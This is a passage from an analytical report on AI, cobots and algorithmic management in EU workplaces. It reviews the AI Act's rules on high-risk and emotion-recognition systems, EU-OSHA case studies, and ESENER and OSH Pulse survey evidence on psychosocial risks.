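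This shifts to developers some of the responsibility that Moore's thesis about implementation, read narrowly, places on employers. Suppose a company sells warehouse software that counts toilet breaks as idle time. An employer can implement it well by switching that feature off. But a developer who leaves the feature out protects workers in every warehouse that buys the software, including those where the manager would have left it on.

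How a company implements these systems also matters. Several experts told the team that a company run by command and control will use them mainly to monitor people, while one that involves its workers will use the same tools to support them. This agrees with Moore's thesis, but it is expert opinion and not based on a comparison of two companies. One expert gave the example of an agreement that lets workers wear Google smart glasses for only six hours at a time, to limit eye fatigue. Such an agreement requires no change to the glasses.

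The experts regarded such agreements as exceptions. They said managers rarely consult workers before introducing AI and at best inform them when it arrives. Many of Moore's recommendations depend on employers choosing to do better. The experts doubted many would, and wanted the law to guarantee workers a say.

### What the law requires

In April 2026 EU-OSHA published another discussion paper, *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems*, which John Bolte and Stefania Marassi of The Hague University of Applied Sciences based on a literature review. It examines what the AI Act means for technology intended to protect workers, such as wearables, robots and exoskeletons. According to the university's summary of their conclusions, *AI Act & AI Systems for Occupational Health and Safety*, the Act permits AI that serves safety but restricts or bans systems that employers use for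 emotion recognition or intensive surveillance. The line between the two is often "razor-thin". For example, a camera that detects that a forklift driver is getting tired can also record how long the driver stopped to talk.

The AI Act classes many of the systems in Moore's paper as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants, allocates tasks on the basis of people's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. Employers who use such a system must have competent people oversee it, and must tell workers and their representatives before they start using it. These duties partly meet Moore's recommendation of a "human in command" approach. But the Act only requires that a person be able to step in, rather than make every decision, and that employers inform workers, rather than consult them.

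The rules on emotion recognition are stricter. Marassi (2025) explains in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* that since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the unequal power of employers and workers as the main reason. Marassi notes that the Act also mentions the technology's "limited reliability", an issue that Moore had not raised.

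The ban on emotion recognition has an exception for medical and safety purposes, which the European Commission interprets narrowly in its guidelines. The guidelines also extend the ban to recruitment, as the digital rights organisation CDT (2025) points out. Detecting pain or fatigue doesn't count as emotion recognition, because these are physical states.

An interview tool that infers applicants' emotions from their faces would therefore now be illegal, but a device that detects fatigue, one of the uses Moore had hoped for, falls outside the ban. So does software that looks for signs of a bad mood in the wording of emails, because the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces or voices. Tools outside the ban may still be unlawful, and EU-OSHA stresses that employers must comply with other EU and national laws as well as the AI Act.

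The high-risk rules for employment were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for employment software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, so the safety of AI in cobots, including prevention through design, now depends mainly on what the EU's separate machinery law requires of manufacturers. During the negotiations, industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, opposed moving product laws out of the Act in this way, arguing that the plan rested on a mistaken assumption about existing product-safety law.

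The Platform Work Directive gives gig workers more specific rights, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the directive entitles platform workers to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. They can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions. If an app drops a courier, the courier can demand that a person review the case, although this doesn't stop the app from rewarding speed.

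For other employees, the Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) lists algorithmic management and AI among five areas the law might cover, but warns that the Commission may not propose measures in all of them. The responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December 2026, but no proposal had appeared by 5 December.

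In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that a new law is necessary because a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets, and because the AI Act doesn't cover software outside its definition of AI. They want employers to assess the risks of any algorithmic management system before and during its use, and to suspend it if it does harm. They also want unions to bargain over the design and introduction of these systems, because workers who hear about one shortly before installation have no real influence. In support, they cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. This experiment is better evidence for Moore's advice on consultation than more expert interviews would be, although three firms is a very small sample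 and job quality is not the same as health.

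## Case studies and surveys of workplaces and workers

EU-OSHA also commissioned 16 case studies of organisations that use robots or AI, from a Swedish sawmill to a German cancer centre. Urzí Brancati (2024) summarises them in *Digital technologies at work and psychosocial risks*, which reviews over a hundred of the agency's documents. The two risks she counts most often, in five cases each, are fear of job loss and cognitive overload, which is having to process more information at work than one can cope with. She finds a need for new skills in three cases and distrust of the technology in two. At a Swedish steel manufacturer, for example, workers second-guessed the machines and changed their course, so the company installed biometric doors to keep people away from them.

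These counts are rough, because Urzí Brancati's own appendix lists a sixth case of each of the two main risks. A mention of a risk also doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. For example, a Norwegian gas company raised the possibility of cognitive overload, but none of its operators had reported any. Five of the 16 case studies don't explicitly name a psychosocial risk.

The researchers interviewed at most five people per company, and a company where a robot had made staff ill would probably not have taken part. The case studies are most useful for showing how a risk arises, or does not arise, in a particular workplace.

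### Two cobots

One of Moore's interviewees had worried that people would have to work at a cobot's pace. EU-OSHA's *Collaborative robot lifting parts in an automotive and industrial supplier* (2023) describes a Slovenian factory where this could easily have happened. Workers there used to lift parts weighing 2.5 to 3.5 kilograms from a production line, inspect them and stack them on a pallet. A cobot now does the lifting 600 to 700 times a day, moving roughly two tonnes in total. It picks up a part and holds it still while the worker inspects it. If the part is good, the worker directs the cobot to put it on the pallet.

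At this step the machine waits for the worker. Workers used to lift, inspect and stack within the time the production line allowed, and now they only inspect. The interviewees said operators felt no pressure to perform, and one said operators were less stressed than before.

But the operators don't fully control the pace. The company slowed the cobot to comply with safety limits on how hard it could hit someone, but kept it above a minimum speed to maintain production. Operators must use it and can't change its program. The interviewees also noticed that operators now do more side tasks and switch between them more often, so their total workload may have gone up. The case study includes no measurements of workload or stress, and much of its information about the operators comes from colleagues who passed on their feedback.

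Many workers, especially older ones, feared that the cobot would replace them. The company told them it wouldn't, and the fear faded as they got used to the machine. Nobody had lost a job by the time the researchers visited. However, interviewees suggested automating all the physical work in the long term, and said that AI might one day do the inspecting too.

A second case, EU-OSHA's *Collaborative robot that automates sewing of bags in automotive supplier industry* (2023), comes from a factory in Portugal. For one week, workers could choose between a sewing cobot and the old manual machine, and they overwhelmingly chose the manual machine. The company then removed the manual machine. According to the case study, the workers had been reluctant to change their routine and unsure whether the cobot was safe, but they adapted easily. They seem to have had no alternative once the manual machine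 was gone. The one operator the researchers interviewed liked the cobot and said her colleagues considered it the best post on the line.

The cobot saves so much time that the company could let workers change posts every two hours instead of spending all eight hours at one machine. According to the case study, the company could have kept the old shifts. This illustrates Moore's thesis about implementation, since the same robot would have worked with either arrangement, and staying at one machine is much more monotonous. Skills were also lost, because the factory no longer trains people at that post in industrial sewing.

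The case gives less support to her advice on consultation. Urzí Brancati attributes the success of the Portuguese cobot largely to training and the involvement of workers. But according to the case study, workers took no part in the decision or the design, and became involved only when they needed training. If anything, the company got a good result, by its own account, without consulting them first.

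Neither cobot uses AI. The one in Slovenia repeats preprogrammed movements. Both cases are therefore evidence about the cobots Moore discussed, but not about AI, the subject of her paper.

### What workplaces report

EU-OSHA's workplace survey, ESENER, includes far more employers than the case studies. The respondent is the person who knows most about safety in each workplace, who may be the owner, a manager or a safety representative. The 2019 survey covered the digital technologies each workplace used and the risks present there. About 13% of workplaces had machines or software that determined the content or pace of work, 10% had systems that monitored performance, and 5% used wearables.

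Reinhold and colleagues compared the risks in workplaces that used no digital technology with those in workplaces that used either these technologies or robots that interact with workers.

| Share of EU workplaces reporting the risk (%) | Robots | Systems that set content or pace | Systems that monitor performance | Wearables | No digital technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 61 | 59 | 60 | 59 | 47 |
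| Poor communication or cooperation | 32 | 29 | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| Fear of job loss | 21 | 20 | 22 | 19 | 13 |
| Long or irregular hours | 34 | 32 | 34 | 35 | 24 |
| Difficult customers, patients or pupils | 60 | 61 | 66 | 66 | 62 |

Most of these risks are clearly more common in workplaces that use the technologies, but so are physical risks that the technologies can't have caused. For example, 51% of workplaces with monitoring systems report risks from chemical or biological substances, compared with 36% of those with no digital technology. Workplaces that buy these systems evidently differ from the others in many ways.

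The team therefore used regression models, which try to compare workplaces that are otherwise similar. Some links remained:

- robots went with time pressure and with long or irregular hours;
- systems that set the content or pace of work went strongly with time pressure;
- monitoring systems went with poor communication or cooperation;
- wearables went with long or irregular hours.

The link between robots and fear of job loss was no longer statistically significant.

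The second result is the closest that ESENER comes to supporting Moore's argument about pace, but Reinhold and colleagues say that it could reflect how common these systems are in manufacturing. They are less careful elsewhere. They find that robots are associated with repetitive movements, and conclude that robots make work more repetitive. They also find that wearables are associated with tiring positions, but suggest that workplaces with tiring work are more likely to use wearables. Both explanations are reasonable, but the statistics don't establish the direction of causation in either case.

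Workplaces in ESENER also reported whether they had discussed the possible health effects of their technology with employees. Of those with wearables, 51% had, compared with 38% of those with monitoring systems, 36% with robots and 34% with systems that set the content or pace of work, although these last systems had the strong link with time pressure. Of the workplaces that held discussions, 77% talked about the need for continuous training, Moore's favourite remedy, and 21% about fear of job loss, one of her main worries.

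The next ESENER took place in 2024 and covered over 41,000 workplaces in 30 countries, according to EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*. EU-OSHA's announcement *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns* reports that 35% of workplaces with at least one digital technology had consulted employees about its effects on health and safety. This was up from 24% in 2019, but about two thirds still reported no consultation. Workplaces also linked digital technology to more intense work (34%), information overload (32%) and a blurred line between work and private life (27%). EU-OSHA also notes that fewer workplaces now involve workers in measures against psychosocial risks in general.

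### What workers report

*OSH Pulse 2025* (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025) reports on telephone interviews with 25,688 workers in the 27 EU countries, held between 31 March and 14 April 2025. One question was whether "the use of digital technologies in your workplace" had certain effects. The OSH Pulse survey of April and May 2022 included a similar question.

| Effect of digital technologies | Yes in 2022 (%) | Yes in 2025 (%) |
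|---|---|---|
| Determine the speed or pace of work | 52 | 48 |
| Result in working in isolation ("working alone" in 2022) | 44 | 30 |
| Increase workload | 33 | 28 |
| Reduce opportunities to use knowledge and skills | not asked | 19 |

The 48% of workers who said that technology determined their pace didn't necessarily mean that it sped them up. At least 20% of all workers said this but didn't say that technology increased their workload. Most of the 48% also didn't use AI software in their main job, since only 18% of all workers did. Only 32% of workers used any advanced technology, a group that also includes wearables and robots, so at least a third of the 48% used nothing more advanced than a computer or a phone.

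The fall in isolation is also doubtful. Belli and De Keulenaer suggest that work may have returned to normal after the pandemic, when many people worked from home. But the share of people who worked mostly from home fell by only four points, from 17% to 13%, while isolation fell by 14 points. In Slovenia, isolation fell from 69% to 12%. A change that large in three years probably has more to do with the new wording than with changes in Slovenian workplaces. Someone who works alone may say so and still not feel isolated.

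On deskilling, 22% of manual workers said technology reduced their opportunities to use their skills, compared with 18% of those in professional, technical and senior administrative jobs. We would expect a difference in this direction from Moore's example of factory workers with tablets, though perhaps a bigger one.

A separate question covered algorithmic management. Workers said whether, to their knowledge, their organisation used digital technology to:

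- allocate their tasks, working time or shifts automatically (27%);
- have customers, colleagues or others rate their performance (26%);
- give them automated instructions (26%);
- supervise or monitor their work and behaviour (25%).

Automatic allocation had fallen from 30% in 2022, while ratings and monitoring had hardly changed. The 2025 survey added the question about instructions and dropped one that would have been useful here, on whether digital technology increased surveillance of workers at work. In 2022, 37% of workers had said it did.

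### Why the estimates differ

ESENER found monitoring systems in 10% of workplaces, while OSH Pulse found that 25% of workers were monitored. A 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, found that 17% of workers were monitored to a large extent. These figures could all be right because they measure different things.

One reason is that ESENER counts workplaces and the other two count workers. If a warehouse with 450 employees monitors its staff and ten shops with five employees each do not, 9% of these workplaces use monitoring, but 90% of the workers are monitored.

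The wording of the questions also affects the answers. A clerk whose software records only her login times could answer yes to OSH Pulse but wouldn't say that her employer monitors her to a large extent.

Managers and workers may also see the same workplace differently. Urzí Brancati notes that 26% of workers in OSH Pulse 2022 reported poor communication as a problem, compared with only about 18% of workplaces in ESENER 2019. Workers, however, may not know what their employer's software records, which was one of Moore's complaints about people analytics.

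Respondents may also misunderstand the question. Among people who earned most of their income on digital platforms, 30% said in the OSH Pulse survey that customers or others rated their performance, barely more than the 26% of all workers. This is hard to believe, since the survey's examples of platforms included Uber and Deliveroo. Perhaps many drivers and couriers don't think of an app as "the organisation where you work". The survey may therefore understate the extent of algorithmic management on the platforms that worried Moore.

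### Correlation and cause

A worker who says that software has increased her workload may well be right, but she can't know what her workload would have been without it. Her employer may have cut staff in the same month, for example. People who are already stressed may also be quicker to blame the software, and when the same person reports on both the technology and the harm, her mood can affect both answers.

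Studies of health face the same problem. In the 2022 OSH Pulse data, workers who used digital technology were more likely to report poor mental health at work than those who used none. But only 12% of workers used no digital device, and their jobs probably differ from office work in many other ways. In the same survey, 45.4% of people who worked with computers and the internet reported stress resulting from the pandemic, compared with 41.1% of those whose work wasn't digital. Urzí Brancati says that this difference doesn't identify a causal link, and mentions teachers who suddenly had to teach online. The pandemic caused much of their stress as well as their use of the software.

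The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, surveyed about 70,000 workers for a 2025 study. A sample that large makes percentages more precise, but it doesn't separate the effect of a tool from the effect of the kind of employer that buys it. To separate them, researchers would have to follow the same workers before and after their employer introduces a tool, and preferably compare them with similar workers who don't get it.

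An experiment is better still, because researchers decide who gets the treatment. The OECD's experiment on consultation in three German firms is the most direct test so far of any of Moore's recommendations. It is stronger evidence than the Portuguese case, in which the company judged its own success, or the ESENER figures, which measure how often employers consult workers but not whether consultation helps. However, it does not test her claim that the tools harm health.

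### Chatbots and jobs

Moore had said that chatbots make call-centre staff afraid of losing their jobs. The case studies suggest that such fear depends on what the software does. According to Urzí Brancati, EU-OSHA found that workers seemed less afraid of AI software than of robotic arms, because the software often helped with their main task instead of taking it over. A chatbot that answers customers' questions takes over part of the main task, so call-centre workers have more reason to worry than the doctors in the German cancer centre, whose software marks possible polyps on a screen.

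In OSH Pulse 2025, 16% of all workers agreed that they might lose their job within six months. They weren't asked why, so the result doesn't show how many thought AI might be the cause.
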